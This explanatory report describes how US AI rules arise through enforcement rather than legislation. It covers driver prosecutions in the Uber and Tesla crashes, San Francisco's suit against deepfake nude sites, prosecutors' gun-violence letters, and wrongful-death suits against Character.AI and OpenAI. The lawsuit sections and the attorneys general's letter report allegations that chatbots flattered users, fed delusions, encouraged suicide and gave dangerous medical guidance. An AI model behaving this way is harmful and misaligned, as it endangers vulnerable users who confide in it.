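# How prosecutors, state attorneys general, the FTC and private lawsuits set AI rules in the United States before Congress does

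## How enforcement makes rules without a statute

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States are governed mostly by laws that legislators wrote for other problems, such as false advertising, defective goods, pirated books and the misuse of charitable money. Prosecutors, state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and private citizens bring cases under those laws. Each case concerns particular defendants and facts, but competitors watch the outcome and may change their own products before anyone sues them. When an industry's standards emerge from individual cases instead of general rules announced in advance, lawyers call it regulation by enforcement.

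Congress has passed no general AI statute, only provisions that the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as more targeted. The broader proposals are still bills, and in late September News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act before the November elections.

A few states have begun to pass laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which only a handful of companies build. Since January 2026, California has required developers of these models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). These laws add to a patchwork in which many enforcers act separately under different laws, with no single authority over them.

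### Who can bring a case

Local prosecutors are the most numerous enforcers. Browne and Motivans (2024), in *Prosecutors in State Courts, 2020*, counted 2,347 offices that handle serious crimes in state courts. Each is typically led by a district attorney, who is usually elected locally and covers one or more counties (Bureau of Justice Statistics, *National Prosecutors Survey Series*). District attorneys have wide discretion over whom to charge and can get evidence through search warrants and grand jury subpoenas. Most offices have too few lawyers for a long case against a large technology company. Nearly three-quarters serve fewer than 100,000 people and have about four lawyers each, while the 51 largest average 235.

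A California district attorney can seek civil remedies for violations across the state, even though a district attorney's criminal power stops at the county line. The case that settled this did not involve AI. The district attorney of Orange County sued several drug companies for allegedly delaying a cheap version of a cholesterol drug, at the expense of consumers throughout the state. The companies asked the trial court to strike 16 references to "California" from the complaint, hoping to narrow the case, the evidence they would have to hand over and any settlement. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court*, Justice Liu (2020), writing for the California Supreme Court, refused to read a county limit into the state's unfair competition law. A district attorney who alleges violations inside and outside the county can therefore seek a statewide injunction (a court order to do something or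 stop doing it), repayment to victims across the state, and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17204* gives the same right to sue to city attorneys in cities of more than 750,000 people, and to some other city and county lawyers.

California's attorney general had argued against this result. He warned that local prosecutors would race to settle first and keep the penalties for local use, that the state would lose its ability to lead in cases of national importance, and that decades of cooperation between offices would suffer. Justice Liu took these worries seriously but found little evidence for them. The attorney general's one example was a small county's suit against Volkswagen over diesel emissions, which the district attorney had dropped without apparent harm. The attorney general can also take over a local case at any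 time. By contrast, Horner and Kwon (2018) had argued before the ruling, in *The Reach of Local Power*, that confining each prosecutor to one county would force several to sue over the same harm, wasting money and protecting the wrongdoer.

Every state has an attorney general, its chief legal officer. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. The governor appoints the attorney general in five others, the legislature chooses one in Maine, and the state supreme court does so in Tennessee. Attorneys general represent the state and its residents as a body, never an individual. They can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony before filing a suit. They also work in coalitions, which gives them close to national reach as a group.

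Elections affect what state attorneys general pursue. Benesch's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, argues that elected attorneys general feel pressure to act on politically prominent AI risks even where legal standards are unsettled. Some won office by thin margins, including Arizona's attorney general, who won in 2022 by fewer than 280 votes. *Does Method Matter?* (2025), a law review article, adds that elected attorneys general are more likely than appointed ones to seek higher office later.

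The FTC has authority over businesses nationwide, except exempt ones such as banks. The President nominates its commissioners and the Senate confirms them for seven-year terms. The President could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance until the Supreme Court struck down that protection on June 29, 2026, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The President can now dismiss commissioners at will, so the FTC's approach to AI may change faster after an election than it used to.

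The FTC has strong tools for getting information. Its overview of its powers (FTC, 2025) lists civil investigative demands, which can compel documents, testimony and written answers, and special orders, which require companies to report on their business even when the agency suspects no violation. Recipients can object, first to the commission itself, and if a company refuses to comply with a demand, the agency must go to court to enforce it.

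Anyone who has personally been injured can sue without being elected or appointed, and a class action can gather people from many states into one case. Private plaintiffs are at a disadvantage early on because they cannot demand documents until they have filed suit. They must also show personal harm, which public officials often do not have to do. Under California's unfair competition law, for example, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, a requirement that voters added in 2004 and that does not apply to prosecutors.

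### The older laws

Most AI rules set through enforcement come from consumer-protection law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices nationwide, and state consumer-protection statutes impose similar bans within each state.

The standard account of deception is a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to the chairman of a congressional committee. A deception claim has three elements:

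1. A company made a statement, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead. The FTC need not show that anyone was in fact misled.
2. The consumer in question was acting reasonably. If the company aimed at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the test is how an ordinary member of that group would react.
3. The point was material, meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

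The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. A company that advertised its chatbot as safe for teenagers would therefore struggle to argue that the claim was unimportant, and the dispute would be over whether it was misleading. Boasts that nobody takes seriously are usually lawful, but the FTC rejected that defence for a television antenna sold as an "electronic miracle". Fine print does not necessarily correct a misleading headline.

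Unfairness is a separate claim that doesn't require a false statement. The practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. California's statute also covers any "unlawful" business practice, so a prosecutor can sue over a breach of another law as unfair competition.

Product liability makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product or a missing warning. In a typical design-defect claim, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant supplied a product, that its design was defective when it left the defendant's control, and that the defect caused the injury during foreseeable use. States differ on what counts as defective. Some courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Others weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and many of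 those require the plaintiff to identify a feasible safer design. Under either test, the plaintiff usually doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless. In AI cases, even the first element is contentious, because defendants can argue that a chatbot is a service or a form of speech rather than a product.

The remaining theories are narrower. Public nuisance is a claim that someone has unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares, such as safety. It suits governments because a court can order the defendant to clean up the problem. Copyright law lets the owner of a book or picture sue over unauthorised copying, and defendants usually argue fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Charity law requires a nonprofit to use its assets for its stated purpose, and attorneys general enforce it. Pennsylvania has used licensing law to sue the company Character.AI over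 chatbots that allegedly posed as licensed doctors, as *Compliance in the wild west* (Taylor, Friedman and Waltz, 2026) describes. Criminal law has the harshest penalties and the highest standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt. A prosecutor must usually prove what the defendant knew or intended, which is difficult when a machine produced the words.

### How one case changes an industry

Section 5 shows how far cases can go without legislation. Congress banned deceptive practices without defining the term. The FTC brought cases for decades and tried to distil them into principles in its 1983 letter. Two commissioners dissented from the letter. The chairman had wanted Congress to define the term in the statute, but three of his colleagues thought that unnecessary. Heather, of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes the result as an open-ended power to shape the law case by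 case, which courts check only on appeal.

The FTC can also write general rules against unfair or deceptive practices that bind everyone. But it must first have reason to believe that a practice is "prevalent", and then offer hearings with limited cross-examination. A practice that only one or two AI companies have recently adopted is unlikely to qualify. A single case is quicker, and it can affect other companies in several ways.

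An appellate ruling has the most legal force because it is binding precedent, which lower courts must follow even when it seems likely to be overruled. The Supreme Court had remarked in recent years that its 1935 decision protecting FTC commissioners rested on reasoning that had not stood the test of time. Those remarks were dicta, comments that are not needed to decide a case and that bind no one. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) recounts how the federal appeals court in Washington kept applying the 1935 decision until the Supreme Court overruled it. Geography also limits a ruling's force. The *Abbott* decision binds every lower court in California, but in Nevada it is only persuasive precedent, which a judge may follow if convinced. A company that sells one product nationwide may still find it simplest to comply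 everywhere.

Other judges don't have to follow a trial court's ruling, which binds only the parties, but they often read it, especially when no court has decided the question before. In February 2026, a federal trial judge in New York held that a defendant's exchanges with a public chatbot about his case were not confidential in the way that conversations with a lawyer are. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke told its readers to expect the ruling to affect litigation and investigations by attorneys general.

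A settlement binds those who sign it, without a court deciding whether the company broke the law. A company that agrees to change its product for several states will often change it for all of them, and Benesch warns clients that settlements may impose nationwide changes even where state laws differ. Enforcers can also obtain terms that they would struggle to win at trial. In a May 2026 settlement, seven attorneys general got the messaging platform WeChat to use AI tools to detect money laundering and drug trafficking. But a settlement cannot easily stop other officials from acting. A California district attorney agreed with a nursing-home operator that only he could enforce their settlement and that the state would bring no further suits over the same conduct. In 1979, an appeals court held that the attorney general could intervene and ask to have the judgment set aside.

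A consent order is a settlement with an agency such as the FTC. The company can sign without admitting liability, but it gives up its right to challenge the order in court. The FTC publishes the proposed terms for comment, normally for thirty days, before deciding whether to make them final. Once the order is final, the company owes a civil penalty for each violation of it, whereas a first breach of Section 5 ordinarily carries no fine. The order binds only the company that signed it, but competitors read it to learn what the FTC currently considers unfair or deceptive, and they can copy its terms to avoid a similar case.

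If the FTC wins an order after a contested hearing, it can also seek penalties from other companies that do the same thing, provided it proves they actually knew the practice was unlawful. It typically does this by showing that it sent them a copy or summary of its decision. A settlement spares the company a trial and does not expose its competitors to these penalties.

A complaint contains only one side's allegations, and a warning letter carries even less legal weight. Neither binds anyone, but both show which conduct and legal theories an enforcer has in view. Attorneys general have sent many letters about AI, including one in December 2025 from more than 40 states and territories about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. Taylor and colleagues read such letters as signals of enforcement priorities, and report that attorneys general openly regard lawsuits and large settlements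 as the most effective way to regulate AI for now. They also note that the major AI companies had not publicly responded to the December letter by July 2026. Law firms that advise companies on compliance have a commercial reason to treat every letter as important, so their claims alone are weak evidence that letters change conduct.

Discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, can matter even if the case later fails. If internal messages about a known risk become public, they can supply facts for another plaintiff's complaint, an attorney general's investigation or a legislator's bill. But judges can seal sensitive material, and FTC investigations are normally confidential, although the agency may share what it finds with other enforcement agencies.

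### What counts as precedent

Strictly, a precedent is a court's decision on a point of law. AI has produced few of these from appellate courts, because most matters so far have settled or have got no further than early rulings. People who write about AI cases often use the word more loosely, for any notable outcome. The FTC has also used it loosely, describing its own cases in its food advertising policy as a growing body of precedent by which advertisers can judge their claims. Precedents in this looser sense are a good guide to what an enforcer will attack next.

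Early rulings often leave open whether the defendant broke the law. A judge who refuses to dismiss a lawsuit assumes for the moment that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would add up to a violation, so the plaintiff still has to prove them. A temporary injunction, which applies while a case is pending, rests partly on a prediction about who will win that may turn out wrong. Even *Abbott*, a unanimous decision of a state's highest court, came at a preliminary stage. It settled what a district attorney may ask for, but not whether the drug companies had done anything unlawful.

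## Local prosecutors

As of early December 2026, no local prosecutor appears to have charged an AI developer with a crime over what its system did. The defendants in the best-known criminal cases about automated systems were drivers. Local lawyers have pursued AI companies only through civil suits and letters.

### Who answers for an automated car

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber paid a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel and take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot punish anyone, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated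 Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had set the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the driver to do so. Wamsley (2019) reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that the system wasn't designed to alert the driver either. Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

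The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's distraction by her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and the lack of an adequate way to address the complacency that sets in when a car mostly drives itself. Arizona's weak supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk also contributed. A prosecutor reading those findings could have considered charges against both the driver and the company.

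Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, because they had earlier joined Uber in a public safety campaign. Yavapai's county attorney, Sheila Polk, agreed to take it "for a charging decision only", according to ABC15's *Yavapai County Attorney clears Uber in deadly self-driving car crash in Tempe*. In March 2019 she wrote that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a corporation, but she gave no reasons (Jones Day, 2019). Her letter recommended that an expert analyse the crash video to establish what the driver should have seen. It did not rule out charges against Uber's managers or employees, but none followed.

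Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony, in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completes it, the court can reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour. Newsday (2023) reported that the authorities said she had been streaming a television show on a phone, while her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat as she read work messages on a company phone. Her lawyers also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided which account was true or how much Uber was to blame.

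The second case began with a crash in Gardena, a suburb of Los Angeles, in December 2019. Kevin Aziz Riad was using Autopilot, Tesla's partly automated driving system, when his car left a freeway at 74 miles per hour, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people inside. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged him in October 2021 with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash while using such a system.

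Aziz Riad pleaded not guilty but later changed his plea to no contest, which let him accept a conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison. In June 2023 a judge gave him two years of probation, with 90 days of house arrest, 31 days of work service and 100 hours of community service, according to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla ‘Autopilot’ crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*. He later had to pay just over $23,000 in restitution.

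Lorena Ochoa, whose husband died in the crash, thought both the driver and Tesla deserved harsher consequences. The district attorney's office said it had agreed to the plea after considering all the evidence. Legal experts quoted in the Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023) saw the felony charges as a warning to drivers that they cannot leave the driving to the software. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, said that people should answer for losing control of a two-ton vehicle, but that nothing suggested the driver, Aziz Riad, had meant to kill anyone.

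Tesla faced consequences over the same crash from a federal regulator and a civil suit, not from a prosecutor. The federal road safety regulator had included the Gardena crash in a two-year investigation of Autopilot crashes. On the day of the restitution hearing, Tesla recalled more than 2 million vehicles to update the software that checks whether drivers are paying attention, according to Fortune's *Tesla driver who killed 2 people while using autopilot must pay $23,000* (2023). Tesla later settled a civil suit over the two deaths, soon after losing a trial in Florida over another crash, according to FreightWaves' *Tesla settles two California Autopilot suits after recent Florida loss*.

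Texas prosecutors took the same approach in July 2026, when they charged a driver with manslaughter after his Tesla hit a house near Houston and killed a 76-year-old woman. Court papers showed that he had been using the car's driver-assistance system (Reuters, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home*, 2026). The federal regulator is investigating that crash too (Chen, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter for Texas crash that killed a woman*, 2026).

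These cases suggest an informal rule that the person supervising an automated car faces the criminal charge while the company deals with regulators and civil suits. No court has established this rule. Two plea deals, a pending charge and an unexplained letter bind nobody outside those cases, and another prosecutor could still charge a manufacturer. Smith cautioned in 2019 that Polk's letter did not exonerate Uber and said little about the liability of developers in future crashes.

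The prosecutions also probably did not change how companies built their systems. After the Tempe crash, but well before anyone charged Vasquez, Uber pulled its test cars out of Arizona, the governor banned it from testing there, and other companies slowed their plans for driverless taxis.

The rule only makes sense if a human has agreed to watch the machine and can realistically step in. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Vasquez case, questions whether anyone can respond instantly when a system that has been driving by itself suddenly fails. Chatbots are a harder case because usually nobody is assigned to watch them. If a user plans a shooting with a chatbot's help, a prosecutor can charge the user, but nobody else may have seen the conversation as it happened, so the only other obvious defendant is the company.

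### San Francisco's suit over fake nude images

In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 websites that used AI to turn ordinary photographs of women and girls into fake nude images. His office said the sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year.

Chiu sued on behalf of all Californians under the state's unfair competition law. He did not need a victim to act as plaintiff, which matters when victims may be schoolchildren or may not know who made the images. The law bans "unlawful" business practices, and he alleged that the operators had broken state and federal laws against deepfake pornography, revenge pornography and child sexual abuse material. Some of those are criminal laws, but because his suit was civil, he had to show only that the operators had more likely than not broken them.

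He asked the court to shut the sites down and impose civil penalties. He sued the businesses that sold the fake images but not the developers of the underlying image models, so the case did not test what developers owe to people harmed by their models' users.

By June 2025, Chiu's office reported that ten of the sites had gone offline or were no longer accessible in California. One operator, Briver LLC, had settled, agreeing to pay $100,000 in civil penalties and accepting a permanent injunction against running such sites. The result was quick for a local office but incomplete. The injunction covers only Briver, and a site that blocks visitors from California can still serve people elsewhere. Some of the operators were abroad or hard to identify, which makes it difficult to collect penalties or stop them from reopening under another name.

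The federal Take It Down Act became law on May 19, 2025, nine months after Chiu sued. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. Publishing them carries up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a minor. The act also gave online platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC enforces that duty.

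Chiu's suit came before the act passed, but it did not prompt the bill, which Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had introduced in June 2024, about two months before he sued. Teenage victims and their families campaigned for the bill. The suit may have added some publicity while Congress was considering it, but the House vote was 409 to 2, so the bill would probably have passed without that publicity.

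The act applies to people who publish the images and to platforms that host them, but it does not ban websites from generating them. Chiu was trying to close the websites that did so, so California's older consumer law still covers conduct that the newer federal law does not.

### The letters on gun violence

Twenty-one prosecutors wrote to ten technology companies on December 3, 2026, asking them to stop chatbots from helping people plan shootings. They wrote as members of Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a coalition led by Manhattan's district attorney, Alvin Bragg, and the city attorney of Columbus, Ohio, Zach Klein. The signers included all five of New York City's district attorneys and the top prosecutors in Denver and Seattle. The letters went to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snap, X and Character.AI, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards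 to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

The prosecutors argued that chatbots tend to mirror what users write and so can reinforce violent or suicidal impulses. They cited three cases: a mass shooting in Canada, a suicide in Texas, and the suicide of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had discussed it with a Character.AI chatbot. They asked for five safeguards:

1. Chatbots should refuse to give information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to modify a firearm illegally, avoid a background check or build an untraceable gun.
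2. When a user shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent, the chatbot should switch to a crisis response. The user should not be able to undo this by rephrasing the request or calling it role play.
3. People should review high-risk conversations about firearms, and companies should refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams.
4. Each company should publish its firearm policies in one place.
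5. Companies should keep auditing these safeguards for as long as the service runs.

None of this is binding, and companies can legally decline the meetings the prosecutors requested. ABC News reported no replies from the companies, although they had very little time to respond.

OpenAI already did some of what the prosecutors wanted. Its rules prohibit using ChatGPT for violence or self-harm, but the prosecutors complained that the rules mention weapons only in general terms and do not require the company to alert the police when a user plans to hurt someone. In the Canadian case, OpenAI had banned an account linked to the person responsible for the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not tell the police because the activity fell short of its reporting threshold. According to *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026), OpenAI told Canadian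 officials in February that it would refer the same account to the police under its revised criteria. In April the company said that trained staff review possible threats and can report imminent, credible ones.

OpenAI had lowered its threshold for calling the police months before the American letters arrived. A mass shooting and questions from a national government are more plausible causes of that change than anything a local prosecutor did. The letters ask for a firmer commitment than the company has made, because its staff can still decide not to report a threat. But a duty to report could lead police to question novelists, hunters or people who had confided in a chatbot while distressed, and some people in crisis might stop asking for help.

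In June 2026 the same coalition had written to three makers of 3D printers, asking them to block their machines from producing guns. New York had already passed a law requiring such technology on printers sold in the state. Prosecutors Against Gun Violence's *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies* (2026) describes the request as applying New York's standard nationwide. The manufacturers would have to build the feature for New York anyway, so extending it to other states would take little more. No comparable law covers chatbots and guns, so the AI companies' reasons to agree are mainly reputation and fear of later lawsuits.

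That fear may be reasonable, because a company that has received a detailed written warning will find it harder to argue later that it did not know about the danger. The warning could help a plaintiff or prosecutor show that the company was reckless, but only if the harm closely resembles what the letters described.

### Why a local case against a developer is difficult

Criminal cases against drivers are easier to prove than cases against AI companies. In Tempe, a camera had recorded where Vasquez was looking. A chat log can show exactly what a machine wrote to a user, but it is weak evidence of what anyone at the company knew or intended. To learn that, a prosecutor would need internal messages, test results and probably testimony from employees.

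Even with that evidence, the prosecutor has to connect a guilty state of mind to the corporation. Many states follow some version of the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws. Under the code, a company is usually guilty of a serious crime only if its board or a senior manager authorised the conduct or recklessly tolerated it. The failures the NTSB found at Uber were spread across the organisation and may not have been any one manager's decision. A chatbot's behaviour may not be any one manager's decision either, because it depends on training data, many engineers' choices and what the user types.

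Florida's attorney general, who has far more resources than a county prosecutor, is criminally investigating OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University. He is also pressing for a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring on companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. This suggests that he does not expect existing criminal law to be enough.

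Most local offices are too small to sustain a case like that while also handling the county's robberies and assaults. The driver prosecutions were slow even without a corporate defendant. More than five years passed between the Tempe crash and Vasquez's plea, and about three and a half between the Gardena crash and Aziz Riad's sentence. An AI company could replace its model several times in that period, so the court would be judging a product no longer in use.

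Prosecutors must also show that enough of a crime happened within their territory. A chatbot's user may be in one state, its developer in another and the victim in a third. San Francisco partly avoided this problem by bringing a civil suit on behalf of all Californians. But most of the prosecutors who signed the gun-violence letters work outside California and cannot use its law. DeepSeek, one of the companies they wrote to, is based in China, where an American district attorney's subpoena has no force of its own.

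## Private lawsuits over chatbot deaths and copied books

Private plaintiffs have gotten further in court against AI developers than local prosecutors have. Plaintiffs don't have to prove a crime, they can sue a company based in another state, and lawyers will often take a strong case for a share of the award instead of a fee. The most important suits have come from families who blame chatbots for suicides and other deaths, and from authors and publishers who object to companies copying their work to train AI models. The families sue mostly under product liability and negligence law. They have won early rulings and settlements but apparently no verdict, while the copyright cases have already produced decisions on whether companies broke the law.

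### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida teenager, began using Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. His mental health declined severely soon afterwards, according to the complaint described in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. He allegedly fell in love with a chatbot playing Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* and took its replies as encouragement to kill himself. He died in February 2024.

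His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court in Florida that October. Her lawyers call it the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. The defendants were Character Technologies, which runs the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google. The founders had developed the technology at Google, which later licensed it back and rehired key engineers.

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit, arguing that the First Amendment protects chatbot output. On May 21, 2025, she let most of the suit proceed. The Free Speech Center reported that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she accepted that users have a right to receive the chatbot's words and that the company could invoke that right on their behalf. The defendants could therefore have raised free speech again later in the case.

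Conway treated the app as a product for claims about alleged design defects, such as the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems. She reasoned that Setzer's harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects. She did not treat the app as a product for claims about the ideas or expression in the conversations, such as a claim over a particular sentence from the Daenerys chatbot.

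Eric Goldman, a law professor, argues in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that this line is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is stronger for some features than for others. A court can assess an age check without reading any conversations, but not a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users, because the flattery consists of words. Many of the later suits against OpenAI depend on features like flattery.

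Goldman also thought it obvious that words strung together are speech, whoever the speaker is. He cited *Angelilli v. Activision*, an Illinois case in which the court rejected similar claims about the gaming platform Roblox on free-speech grounds. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by the conservative think tank AEI, likewise called the ruling a mistake. Goldman further argued that the government cannot require age checks online, so an app cannot be defective for lacking them. The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month later in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages.

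Conway also kept Google in the case. Garcia had alleged that Google supplied a component of the app, the underlying model, and that Google employees had warned in 2021 that people might read too much into such a system's words. Goldman feared that this reasoning could make model suppliers liable for whatever other businesses build with their models. That would be a large change for frontier model developers, which sell access to many other companies. But Google's alleged involvement was unusually close, since Garcia said it had helped integrate the model into the app and provided computing services tailored to the startup.

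Conway's ruling did not decide whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death. A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, as the free-speech group FIRE explains on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, so no jury heard the evidence. A small website that tracks such cases, swspeech.pages.dev, dates the settlement to January 7, 2026. The parties did not disclose its terms.

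Neither the settlement nor Conway's order binds anyone outside the case, but the order encouraged more suits. Garcia's lawyers, from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, later represented five other families against Character.AI and then sued OpenAI.

### Raine and the coordinated cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had guided him through tying a noose and offered to help write a suicide note, according to Carrier Management (2025).

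OpenAI answered in November that Raine had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT the way it was programmed to work. Under product liability law, a seller is usually not liable for misuse that nobody could have foreseen. OpenAI would struggle to show that it could not foresee teenagers confiding in a popular chatbot, whatever its terms allowed. Its better argument may be about causation, because a jury would have to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in a suicidal person's life.

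In the same month, the lawyers behind *Garcia* asked California's courts to put eight cases, including *Raine*, before one judge. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) granted the request on February 3 and added four more cases. The proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (No. 5431).

Four of the seven cases whose plaintiffs asked for coordination concern deaths, and the other three concern harm to the plaintiffs themselves. The twelve cases also include a suit by First County Bank, which represents the estate of a Connecticut woman killed by her son. The bank alleges that ChatGPT fed the son's delusions.

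The lawyers' petition describes the alleged defects:

- ChatGPT remembered intimate details from earlier conversations.
- It imitated human empathy.
- It agreed with users and affirmed their feelings too readily.
- It prolonged conversations and was always available, so it could displace people in a user's life.

The plaintiffs also say that OpenAI did too little safety testing and failed to warn users. Many of the claims focus on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one in which the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after it was upgraded to GPT-4o.

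OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and First County Bank opposed it. Delay is a likely reason for the split. The order paused every case until a new judge took over, which stopped further challenges to the complaints and most disputes over evidence. It also made OpenAI's own pending request for a pause unnecessary. Six months later the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the plaintiffs' legal team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned the lawyers to work together without undue delay. Microsoft is now also a defendant.

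Coordination could still give the families a ruling that binds other courts, which *Garcia* did not. One judge will decide shared questions, such as whether ChatGPT is a product, for every case in the proceeding. If the losing side appeals and the state's Court of Appeal publishes its decision, that decision will bind trial judges throughout California. As of early December 2026, no judge in the proceeding appears to have ruled on OpenAI's liability or set a trial date.

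The Tech Justice Law Project and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco on October 14, 2026, and expect these to be added to the proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day, making similar claims.

Newer private suits involve other kinds of harm. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. In Florida, a woman has sued OpenAI in federal court over the shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI responded that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's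 Crimes*. That defence is stronger here than in a suicide case, because the victims had no relationship with OpenAI and another person chose to attack them.

### Federal immunity for online content

Chatbot companies may also argue that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars these suits. The 1996 law generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation on a forum, the victim can sue the user but usually not the forum.

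A chatbot's reply doesn't fit that description well, because the company's own model composed it. The immunity does not cover content that a company helped to create, even in part. A company whose model writes new sentences seems to have done that, though it could respond that the reply draws on the user's prompts and on text that other people wrote.

Plaintiffs also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a chatbot's design instead of its content. They argue that humanlike personas, persistent memory and features that prolong use fall outside the law, according to Mondaq's article. A similar argument has worked against social media companies. In November 2025, a California judge again refused to apply the immunity to claims that their platforms harm young users, and sent three cases to trial as tests for the rest (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*).

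Social media companies mostly display what their users post, so they had a better claim to Section 230 immunity than chatbot companies do, but the social media ruling does not bind the judge in the OpenAI cases. No appellate court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own words, and Conway did not address the question in *Garcia*.

### What the companies changed

After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced changes to ChatGPT, including letting parents limit how teenagers used it and receive alerts if the system detected that a child might be in distress. Character.AI went further, announcing in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and more conservative than its competitors' measures, according to Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company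 Selling Kids' Data*. In 2026, Character.AI added measures to direct users in crisis to mental health resources.

The timing suggests the Raine suit at least hastened OpenAI's announcement. But the company may already have been working on parental controls, and news coverage of Raine's death would have pressured it even without a lawsuit.

The link is weaker for Character.AI, which acted a year after Garcia sued and five months after she won the right to proceed. By then the company faced investigations by several states and an FTC inquiry into companion chatbots. Garcia (2025) had testified to a Senate committee in September, and California passed a law on companion chatbots a few weeks later. Garcia's suit probably contributed to most of that pressure. The states say the suit prompted their investigations, so it may have had more effect through officials and legislators than through the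 court.

The new safeguards, which the two companies announced in blog posts, were also voluntary. No court had ordered them, so neither company could have been held in contempt for removing them.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

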